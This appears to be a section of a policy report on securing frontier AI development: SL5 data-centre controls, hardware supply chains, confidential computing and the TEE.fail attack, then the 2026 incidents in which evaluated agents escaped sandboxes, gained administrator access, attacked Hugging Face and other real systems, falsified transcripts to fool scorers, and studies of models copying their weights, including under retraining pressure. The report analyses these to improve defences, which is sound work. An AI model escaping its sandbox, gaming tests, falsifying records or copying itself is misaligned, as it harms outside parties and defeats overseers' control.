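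The SL5 standard requires rescreening the people with the deepest access every 13 months, less often than the six-month interval Nevo and colleagues suggested for SL3, although intensive monitoring continues between screenings. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state, and think developers may need government help. They also haven't settled how much monitoring is feasible in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

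### Hardware on its way to the site

Chips, cables and power units pass through many hands before installation. IAPS warns that attackers could add a backdoor along the way, even in cooling equipment, and that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. Guo and Tomlinson add that intense demand has shortened design cycles and left a concentrated, poorly secured supply chain.

Under the SL5 standard, buyers test a sample of the accelerators they receive to confirm that each one blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and rejects firmware (a device's built-in software) without a valid signature. They also examine critical components using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

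These checks should catch counterfeits and crude additions. A subtle change to the chip's design would be much harder to find, because every chip in the batch would have it, leaving no clean one for comparison. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want chip makers to protect their own design and manufacturing. A developer can demand this protection in a contract but can't provide it itself.

Using two suppliers is another defence. Under the standard, data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a backdoor in one doesn't expose it. This works for network equipment but is much harder for accelerators, because few companies make them and a developer's software may depend on one maker's chips.

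### Firmware and the management network

Servers in these data centres contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board. It works independently of the main operating system and lets administrators restart the server, update its firmware and read its temperature remotely. An intruder who controls it can change how the server starts up. As Guo and Tomlinson explain, malicious code in the start-up firmware can survive a new operating system and even a new hard drive, so the usual clean-up after a breach doesn't remove it.

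These controllers share a management network, and an intruder there may be able to spread across the whole cluster. IAPS also lists management networks among the routes by which weights could leave, so an outbound limit that covers only the main network would leave this route open.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting the management network in the most sensitive category, isolating it, tightening administrators' access and vetting firmware suppliers. These measures close off some of the most powerful access in the data centre without requiring a new building or a new kind of chip.

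A hardware root of trust is a fixed component that checks the firmware before letting it run, after which each piece of software checks the next. This blocks altered firmware, but not genuine firmware with an undiscovered flaw, so operators still have to install updates quickly. Speed has become more important because the average time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack has fallen sharply since 2018, according to figures that Guo and Tomlinson cite.

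### Keeping tenants apart

Cloud providers often put several customers, or tenants, on the same hardware and separate them with software. A hostile tenant may find a flaw that lets it break out of its own section. It may also find another tenant's data in GPU memory that wasn't cleared between jobs. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers reduced a model's accuracy with a version of Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts memory by rapidly accessing the cells next to it.

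Developers can avoid most of these problems by renting whole machines or whole buildings. Exclusive use adds little cost for a frontier training run, which fills entire clusters anyway. It adds more when serving customers, because demand rises and falls and unused machines still cost money. Tenants with separate machines may also still share a building, its power and its cooling. An article in Lawfare urges companies that handle frontier AI to find out who else uses their data centres, especially those abroad.

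The SL5 standard makes it harder to spread one training run over several sites. It bans direct network links between the enclosures that hold weights, so any data above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make some multi-site training infeasible, and they are asking for better ideas.

### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

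Renting separate machines doesn't keep out the provider's administrators or a hacker who has taken over their accounts. Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights from both, even while the model is running. It relies on a protected area of the hardware, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory the rest of the server can't read.

The developer needs to know that the enclave is real, and that it is running the right program, before sending it the weights. It finds out through remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed description of the software it has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design that works roughly like this:

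1. The developer writes a small program that loads and runs the model. It calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays on a separate key server.
3. The cloud provider's machine starts the program inside an enclave. The hardware takes its own fingerprint of what it has loaded.
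4. The program asks the key server for the key and sends an attestation document. The document contains the fingerprint and a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this program can read. The hardware signs the document with a secret key of its own.
5. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches the approved program. If so, it encrypts the weights' key for that program and sends it.
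6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and runs the model.

The accelerator must also be inside the protected area, because it does most of the calculations. Recent Nvidia GPUs can encrypt the data they exchange with the processor and produce their own attestation document. *C8s* (2026) describes a design for running protected programs across many servers, in which one service checks the processor's and the GPU's evidence together.

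The same procedure can lock weights to approved chips. If the key server gives the decryption key only to approved machines, someone who steals the encrypted file can't run the model elsewhere. This protects only encrypted copies, so a thief could still use an unencrypted copy left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready, or training inside an enclave from the start.

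A more ambitious proposal is a tamper-resistant module built specifically to hold weights. *AI Security Priorities* ranked such a module eighth in importance among possible AI security projects, and confidential computing fourth.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without confidential computing on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With it on, a large model answered requests about 1.5% more slowly on four chips and 3% on eight, and training slowed by 10–13%. On 10,000 chips, a 3% loss would equal the output of 300 chips, and a 13% loss that of 1,300.

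Poor configuration made the performance loss much larger, at 30–40%. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 16 microseconds with protection, compared with 3.5 without it. In one test, a step of text generation involved about 181 commands. Protection made the step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one at a time, but only 4% longer when it sent them as a single bundle. Protection also slows training in a way that bundling can't fix, because the chips constantly exchange data and have to encrypt all of it.

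These are good results, but Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential-computing business. They used a single server, while frontier training needs thousands of chips across many servers, so the overhead at that scale is unknown. Protection also disables some tools engineers use to find slow code, because those tools could reveal protected data.

### What attestation can't guarantee

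A correct fingerprint shows only that the approved program is running. If the program has a bug that lets an attacker read its memory, the attacker can steal the weights even though attestation works. An attacker could also start an old version with a known flaw if the developer forgot to remove it from the approved list. And if someone tampered with the computer that built the program, the developer may have approved malicious code.

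The key server's location matters too. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can change the rules and decrypt the weights. Running the server elsewhere avoids this, provided the developer can build and secure it. For SL4 and SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude from RAND's 2024 recommendations that the key has to stay inside the enclave. This is difficult with current enclaves because some have nowhere permanent to store a key.

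Physical access is a more serious problem. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech on the Intel and AMD processors that provide these enclaves. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. According to SC Media, they used cheap, readily available electronics and exploited the encryption's predictability. The same data stored in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets.

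The researchers extracted the secret keys that sign attestation documents. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. If the key server accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could obtain the key to the weights by compromising a single processor anywhere in the world. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only specific machines in buildings it trusts, but that doesn't help if someone tampers with one of those machines. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

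The attack also worked against Nvidia's protection, although the device was attached to the processor's memory and not the GPU's. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the processor's enclave for part of their security. Thiergart and colleagues consider this a weakness and want future accelerators to control access to their own memory, check their own code and resist tampering.

Confidential computing works well against remote hackers and administrators who never touch the machine, but the developer still depends on locked doors, escorts and vetting to protect against a technician with a few hours alone in the server room.

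### What four documents ask for

The two documents introduced at the start of this section mostly cover improvements to existing kinds of site, while the SL5 standard and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describe sites that would have to be built. RAND's design is for inference, which means running finished models.

| Document | Type of site | Main requests | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
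| Guo and Tomlinson, for NIST (draft, July 2026) | AI data centres in general | Better-protected gateways; extensive logging; checks on every user and device; confidential computing; human approval of critical actions | Building, staff, supply-chain measures, power and cooling, which NIST leaves to a separate project |
| Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) | Sites for training and internal use, with no outside network connection | 43 controls in 10 families, including shielded buildings, vetted staff and more secure chips | Most standard controls, which developers would also need |
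| RAND (August 2026) | Purpose-built SL5 inference sites | Strict separation of parts; links that carry data in only one direction; mathematical proof that critical components work as specified | Training |
| Foundation for American Innovation (February 2026) | Training sites with one owner and one user | Adapted versions of existing standards; protected checkpoints; an isolated management network; plans for AI-specific incidents | Shared sites and inference |

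Much of the difference comes from the attackers each document is meant to stop. NIST's recommendations suit almost any operator but are fairly general, and a site could follow them without coming close to SL5. The SL5 standard is far more specific, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer that implemented only its 43 controls would still lack many ordinary protections.

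The Foundation for American Innovation's advice is the easiest to act on now. The foundation recommends starting with NIST's existing controls for high-risk government systems and noting where they don't fit AI hardware. Developers then don't have to invent their own rules, which would make it hard for outsiders to compare sites.

### Do some measures have to come before construction?

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. They argue that this requires starting some of the work years earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report calling for a secure national AI programme, also argues that developers can't just add security later. IAPS makes the weaker claim that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary.

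The case is strongest for chips. Nobody can add a new memory-protection circuit to a finished chip, so the circuit has to be in the design before the chip maker sends that design to the factory. Features requested after that have to wait for the next generation of chips. This deadline doesn't apply to the design of the building, because an existing data centre can install the better chips when it replaces its old ones.

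Shielding is more closely tied to construction. It has to surround the whole room, including every opening for pipes and cables, and adding it to a running site would probably mean emptying the room and stopping the computers. A developer could move its weights to a smaller shielded room or buy shielded racks instead. That might be enough for storage or a small research cluster, but is unlikely to be enough for a training run that fills the building.

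Vetting, by contrast, can begin at any time, however old the building is. A company may need years to develop a serious programme, which is a good reason to start early.

RAND says developers can build its secure sites today with proven technology, which appears to contradict part of the argument. But these sites would do a much simpler job than those covered by the SL5 standard, which is meant for developers that are still training models and running experiments. RAND's sites would run finished models on fixed software, with limited connections and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. Its design suggests that a developer can protect a finished model from states without waiting for better chips, but would still need a new building.

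The lead-time argument is also incomplete, because the SL5 standard doesn't give the cost of including a measure from the start or of adding it later. It is a sensible engineering judgement that some measures are affordable only before construction, but nobody has shown this with figures. Several specifications are also unsettled, including how much shielding the racks need and whether weights need their own rack, room or building, so a developer that builds to version 0.1 could spend a lot on the wrong thing. For now, it makes more sense to pay for things that keep options open, such as spare space for shielding and early talks with chip makers, than to build a full SL5 site.

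The measures in this section divide roughly as follows:

| Measure | Can a running site add it? |
|---|---|
| Isolating the management network; protecting checkpoints | Yes, mostly through configuration and some network equipment |
| Exclusive use of machines | Yes, if the provider has enough capacity |
| Escorts, two-person rules and vetting | Yes, but hiring and screening take time |
| Interlocking doors | Usually, with building work at the entrances |
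| Confidential computing | Yes, if the chips support it; otherwise only with new chips |
| Shielded racks | Partly, when the operator replaces its hardware |
| A shielded enclosure around a whole hall | Only with major rebuilding |
| Accelerators that protect their own memory and resist tampering | No, except by replacing the chips with a later design |
| Protection against tampering during manufacture | No, because inspection can't reliably clear hardware that is already there |

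### When the computers belong to someone else

A developer that rents its compute can't carry out most of these measures itself. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to protect their data, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the data centre's operator has to protect the site from the users' and the developer's programs. Each party depends on work the others do.

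| Task | Who has to do it |
|---|---|
| Guarding the building, vetting technicians and isolating the management network | Cloud provider |
| Keeping other customers off the machines | Cloud provider, if the developer asks and pays for it |
| Putting memory protection and a secret identity key into the chips | Chip maker |
| Turning on confidential computing and making sure the attestation is accurate | Cloud provider, using the chip maker's hardware |
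| Writing and checking the program that handles the weights | Developer, with the provider able to inspect the code |
| Controlling the key server and removing old programs from the approved list | Developer |

The developer's own tasks are the easiest to overlook. Buying a cloud service labelled "confidential" achieves little if the developer leaves the decryption key in an account that dozens of administrators can change. The provider also has to limit what its own staff can do. Amazon designed its Nitro system to give its operators no access to customers' data on the machines, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside company has checked this. Without such a check, customers can't easily confirm a provider's promise.

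The developer has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can ask for machines that no other customer uses, specify the chip features it needs and insist on outside inspections. Thiergart and colleagues would also have the cloud provider pass these requirements down to its subcontractors, since the person replacing a faulty cable may work for neither the developer nor the provider.

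## Limiting self-deployment and internal use of models

The threats discussed so far involve a person who gains access to the weights or chips. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, now do much of the work inside a developer's network. An agent can do damage there without any human attacker, and it may already have access that a hacker would have to steal.

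### Three separate problems

A model could deploy itself by copying its weights to a computer outside the developer's control, or by doing unapproved work on the developer's own compute, such as starting extra copies of itself. Internal deployment raises a different problem, because a developer may knowingly run a powerful model for its own staff with fewer safeguards than it applies for customers.

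| Problem | Ordinary security measures that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies its weights elsewhere | Outbound limits; few readers of the weights; a second person's approval; encryption tied to approved chips | Agents whose work already gives them access to the weights |
| A model does unapproved work on the developer's compute | Separation between parts of the network; quick software updates; few administrator accounts; logs | Outbound limits don't help, because nothing has to leave |
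| A developer uses a model internally with weaker safeguards | Vetting of staff; limits on who can use the model; isolation; logs | The use is authorised, so access controls let it through |

The security measures that protect weights from theft also cover most of the risk of a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, at no extra cost. A limit on outbound data slows the transfer equally whether a person or a program is sending the weights.

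Ordinary security helps least with internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer's staff usually have its most capable model for weeks or months before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. These models may work close to training systems, safety tests and security controls. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. These versions are useful because testers can't find out how dangerous a model could be if it refuses dangerous requests. Delaney and colleagues still recommend that developers write a new risk assessment for any such version, even if it is no more capable than a model already on sale.

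### Controlling what runs

A developer can't spot an unapproved model process unless it knows which processes it has approved. A register would list each approved running copy of a model, with its version, chips, purpose, approver and end date. Monitoring software would compare the register with what the chips are doing. If a chip is running a process that isn't listed, either someone forgot to register it or it is running without approval.

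The comparison has to be made chip by chip, because nobody would notice a small model in the overall usage figures. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with public weights, on a single chip, which is 0.01% of a 10,000-chip cluster. Larger models are harder to hide because they need more chips. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

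A register can also help a developer find every running version of a model it needs to shut down. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company set out to shut down the family of models mainly responsible. By 23 July staff had reported every workload stopped, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. A complete register would have listed that version, but it wouldn't have revealed the attack at the start, because the agents were running in evaluations that OpenAI had approved.

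Requiring approval to launch moves the check earlier, to before a model starts running. The software that assigns jobs to chips would refuse to start a model without a matching entry in the register, and agents couldn't write entries themselves. A person can't approve every job at a company that starts thousands a day, but could approve an experiment with a maximum number of copies and an end date. The approval system should sit outside the cluster it controls. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, which would have let them change any rules kept inside it, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

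Agents also need credentials, such as passwords, keys or digital tokens, to access other systems. A good credential gives access only to what the task requires, expires when the task ends and belongs to a single agent, so that the logs show which agent took each action. Many of OpenAI's research workloads instead shared one credential for the package service, an internal store from which agents install software. In June, agents used the shared credential as a step towards administrator access.

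Short-lived credentials help only if the system that issues them is secure, though. In July the agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign its credentials, which let them make new ones. Six days later, agents running a different model found material left over from the earlier activity and regained administrator access. After a breach like this, the developer has to replace the signing keys and remove whatever the intruder left behind, as well as cancel the old credentials.

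Developers should test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's commands can affect. If they block all outbound traffic by default, someone has to justify each exception, including indirect connections. OpenAI's sandboxes for hacking tests had no direct internet access, but they could reach a software package service, which could reach the internet. Any service an agent can reach therefore has to be about as secure as the sandbox.

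Logs should record commands, network connections and newly started programs, and agents shouldn't be able to change them. An agent's own transcript isn't enough, because the agent may have falsified parts of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the OpenAI incident. The changes were small, and in the cases they saw the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people.

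Finally, the developer needs a way to stop all its agents at once. This depends on the register, since responders can't stop a process they don't know about. Someone also has to be willing to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run.

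### What happened in 2026

Three organisations disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which agents acted against real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability.

| Incident | Setting | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's internal evaluation, without customer safeguards | Flaws in the package service gave agents internet access; staff missed the significance of earlier warnings | Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories |
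| Anthropic, four incidents disclosed from July to September | Exercises built by one outside partner, without the usual hacking safeguards | A configuration mistake left the internet open | Models broke into real organisations' systems; one deleted records |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 25–28 July | A government test with some safeguards off | The institute had deliberately allowed internet access without saying what was off limits | 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs, none successful |

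None of these organisations reports that a model copied its own weights. The agents ran commands on other people's computers, but the models stayed where their developers could turn them off.

OpenAI's evaluation contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of them. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, breaking into the company's live systems without any human telling them to. They were trying to cheat on the test, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they were mainly looking for information about how it was scored.

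The attack also followed several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents sending each other messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI took the damaged package service offline on 5 July, but it resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came 11 days later, on 19 July. OpenAI says the people in charge of the response on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages between agents were. Better sandboxing would have helped, and so would telling those people what the other team had learned in May.

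Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The models in Anthropic's incidents didn't have to break out of anything, because they already had internet access, although their instructions said they didn't. They were working on exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but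 stopped after concluding that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet, but found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Every newer model correctly described the replay as a simulation before doing harm, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this in a real setting.

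The search for these incidents also shows that logs are of little use if nobody reads them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It did not discover the fourth, which happened in January, until August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

AISI noticed its incident sooner. Its *Incident Report* says that its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Ordinary outbound monitoring caught them even though internet access was on. The institute attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a count quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), says the institute knew of no real-world harm. The law firm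 Pinsent Masons notes that the agents had never been explicitly told what they couldn't do online.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic had started a large security effort in April, well before it knew about the incidents. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights, blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admits that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. OpenAI was similarly monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. Both companies had useful controls but hadn't applied them to some of their riskiest work.

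Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. The rules apply to organisations that test such models with reduced hacking safeguards, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

| Stage | What the tester must do |
|---|---|
| Setting up | Use a secure sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model's API, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Check this before every evaluation. |
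| Trial run | Under close supervision, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it gets out. Confirm that the task has a solution. |
| Instructions | State which targets, actions and networks the model may use. |
| During the test | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If it goes beyond the permitted scope, alert a person and end the run. |

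Two of these rules respond directly to the incidents. Testers must check that a task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way round it. They must also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false statement that there is no internet may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to see whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

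Anthropic also built a classifier that recognises attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. For internal deployment, the company is working on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls may not stop an employee who removes the protections on purpose.

OpenAI now requires risky code to run in separate virtual machines (software that imitates a whole computer), with two independent layers of network controls. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, but tasks that need web pages can use a controlled store of saved ones. Another system monitors models' reasoning and actions during evaluations and training that involve tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity.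 OpenAI is also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company for a given type of agent or task.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different one.

An easier change, running internal agents with the safeguards customers get, may make internal deployment much safer. OpenAI found that agents in the same hacking evaluation were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Some of these safeguards block hacking, so the company can't always use them when measuring a model's full hacking ability, but there is much less reason to leave them off for most internal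 work.

These changes disrupted research. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold in August. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company also paused work on Astra, an upcoming model, until it could move that work to more secure systems. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

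### Can models copy themselves?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working copy, including the weights, the code and the software needed to run them, on other machines without human supervision. Air and colleagues published the latest test of the whole process in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

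| Model | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 13% |
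| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models can't read their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models can install a model on a hacked server, not whether they could get their own weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI.

In another trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India, where the researchers ended the trial. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

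The servers were easy targets, each with one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. They also had suitable chips and enough disk space. The agents knew the target's address, whereas in reality they would have to find a vulnerable server with the right hardware, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. The weights were about 119 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model's, but copying even those out would take 11 days under a limit of 1 megabit per second. The test didn't include newer models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well do better.

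AISI uses a different test, RepliBench, which breaks replication into separate skills such as obtaining compute. In the original 2025 results, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only nine groups. AISI says that models are improving at several of these skills, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

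Reviews of the evidence published since May still sound doubtful. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that current agents can't yet replicate fully autonomously with public techniques. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), from October, calls the evidence speculative and conflicting. But the first relies on AISI's work from 2025, and the second bases its rating on two other studies from that year. Neither conclusion accounts for the jump from 6% to 81% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The reviews are right, however, that nobody has shown a model finding its own targets, getting past real defences and surviving attempts to remove it.

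### Should the limits come first?

Sceptics also argue that a model able to copy itself might never try unless someone told it to. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that no model spontaneously attempted self-replication in its evaluations, even as success on the relevant tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The 2026 incidents are consistent with this, since the agents took many things they shouldn't have but apparently not their own weights.

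Other experiments are less reassuring. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, it copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half tried to replicate. Both experiments created the pressure deliberately, so they don't measure how often models would copy themselves in normal work. But they suggest that a model can try to copy itself without a lasting wish to escape. Copying may just look like a useful step in its task, much as attacking Hugging Face did in July.

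Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, safety arguments based on a model's lack of ability will fail first. If a developer waits for a model to try to copy itself out before adding limits, it may learn of the attempt only after a copy has left. This is a strong reason to have the limits in place before training or testing a more capable model.

These measures differ in how much work and money they take. Separate credentials, blocked outbound traffic, protected logs and a tested way to stop agents also help against human intruders, so a developer should want them even if no model tries to copy itself. A complete register and constant monitoring of models' reasoning take more work, and the case for them depends more on the threat from models. OpenAI says its overhaul took substantial engineering effort and caused significant cost and delay, though part of that came from halting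 research to fix systems already in use.

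## What the measures cost and which belong in a baseline

Developers spend money on equipment, guards, outside testers and extra chips for security, and their engineers spend time building and maintaining the protections. Security measures also slow everyone else's work, for example when researchers wait for someone to approve a request, and delay the release of models and features.

The main drawback of security measures is usually the friction and delay they cause. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can easily afford security keys and testers, but it can't recover a lost month, and its rivals keep working during the delay.

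Friction from security measures is easy to underestimate because each person loses little time. If a new rule takes 15 minutes a day from each of 500 researchers, together they lose 125 hours a day, which is the daily work of about 16 people. Hiring 16 more people might not make up for it, since a researcher who waits an hour for access may also miss the chance to run an experiment overnight. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the cost varied widely.

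A strict rule can greatly slow training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together in near real time. In a speculative example from Thiergart and colleagues, sites that had to make large transfers on encrypted drives, as the draft SL5 standard requires, might exchange model updates only once a day.

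Better engineering can lower some of these costs. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique called dynamic replay. When one machine fails, the remaining machines redo only the lost work instead of going back to a checkpoint. The technique is meant for hardware faults, but it should also reduce the work that must be redone when operators disconnect a machine on suspicion.

### Anthropic's effort from April 2026

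The best public evidence on cost comes from Anthropic. In early April 2026, its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. This work took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring weren't built for. The company was also adding infrastructure too quickly for a security operation of fixed capacity to keep up.

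About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic lists these results:

- fewer people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data
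- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that verify each other's identity before communicating
- the retirement of old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services
- tighter isolation of the environments in which workloads run
- closer monitoring of individual machines, so that unexpected behaviour is visible as it happens

Nothing on the list needs a new building or a new kind of chip, so most of the cost was probably staff time and delayed products. Anthropic hasn't published a total, but hypothetical figures can show the proportions. If 150 engineers worked on this for three months and each costs the company $1 million a year, their time would cost about $38 million. A developer earning $10 billion a quarter would lose $100 million if late features reduced one quarter's sales by 1%.

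In a separate pause in April, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze was meant to help train better-behaved models rather than prevent theft, but it used some of the same scarce research time.

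Anthropic gives no before-and-after numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts lost access or how much research slowed. The effort also missed evaluations. In early December, Faisal relayed a Financial Times report that put Anthropic at or just below SL3, although the reviews behind that rating may not cover all the recent work. An established developer may therefore need more than one quarter of concentrated effort to fully reach SL3.

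### Published estimates

There seems to be no published price for SL3 or SL4. RAND requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, which gives some idea of the scale. It expects SL4 to involve significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than lower levels. At SL5, security comes before keeping systems running, so staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

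The only cost figure for SL5 comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report. Nevo says that building full-scale SL5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated or how many sites it would pay for. The figure also doesn't separate security from the chips and buildings that developers would need anyway. It indicates the size of a possible government programme but is little help in estimating how much security adds to the price of a data centre. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models and don't train new ones.

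The cost of delay is better documented. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. At that rate, a one-month delay would cost about $42 million. The estimate concerns delays such as slow permits and grid connections, but a security requirement that delayed the opening for as long would presumably cost about as much. If a site is already waiting for power, builders could add shielding and secure entrances in the meantime with little or no extra delay.

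### The measures compared

RAND's 2024 report has the most detailed list of measures and singles out some as critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes industry-wide recommendations that become stricter as models become more capable.

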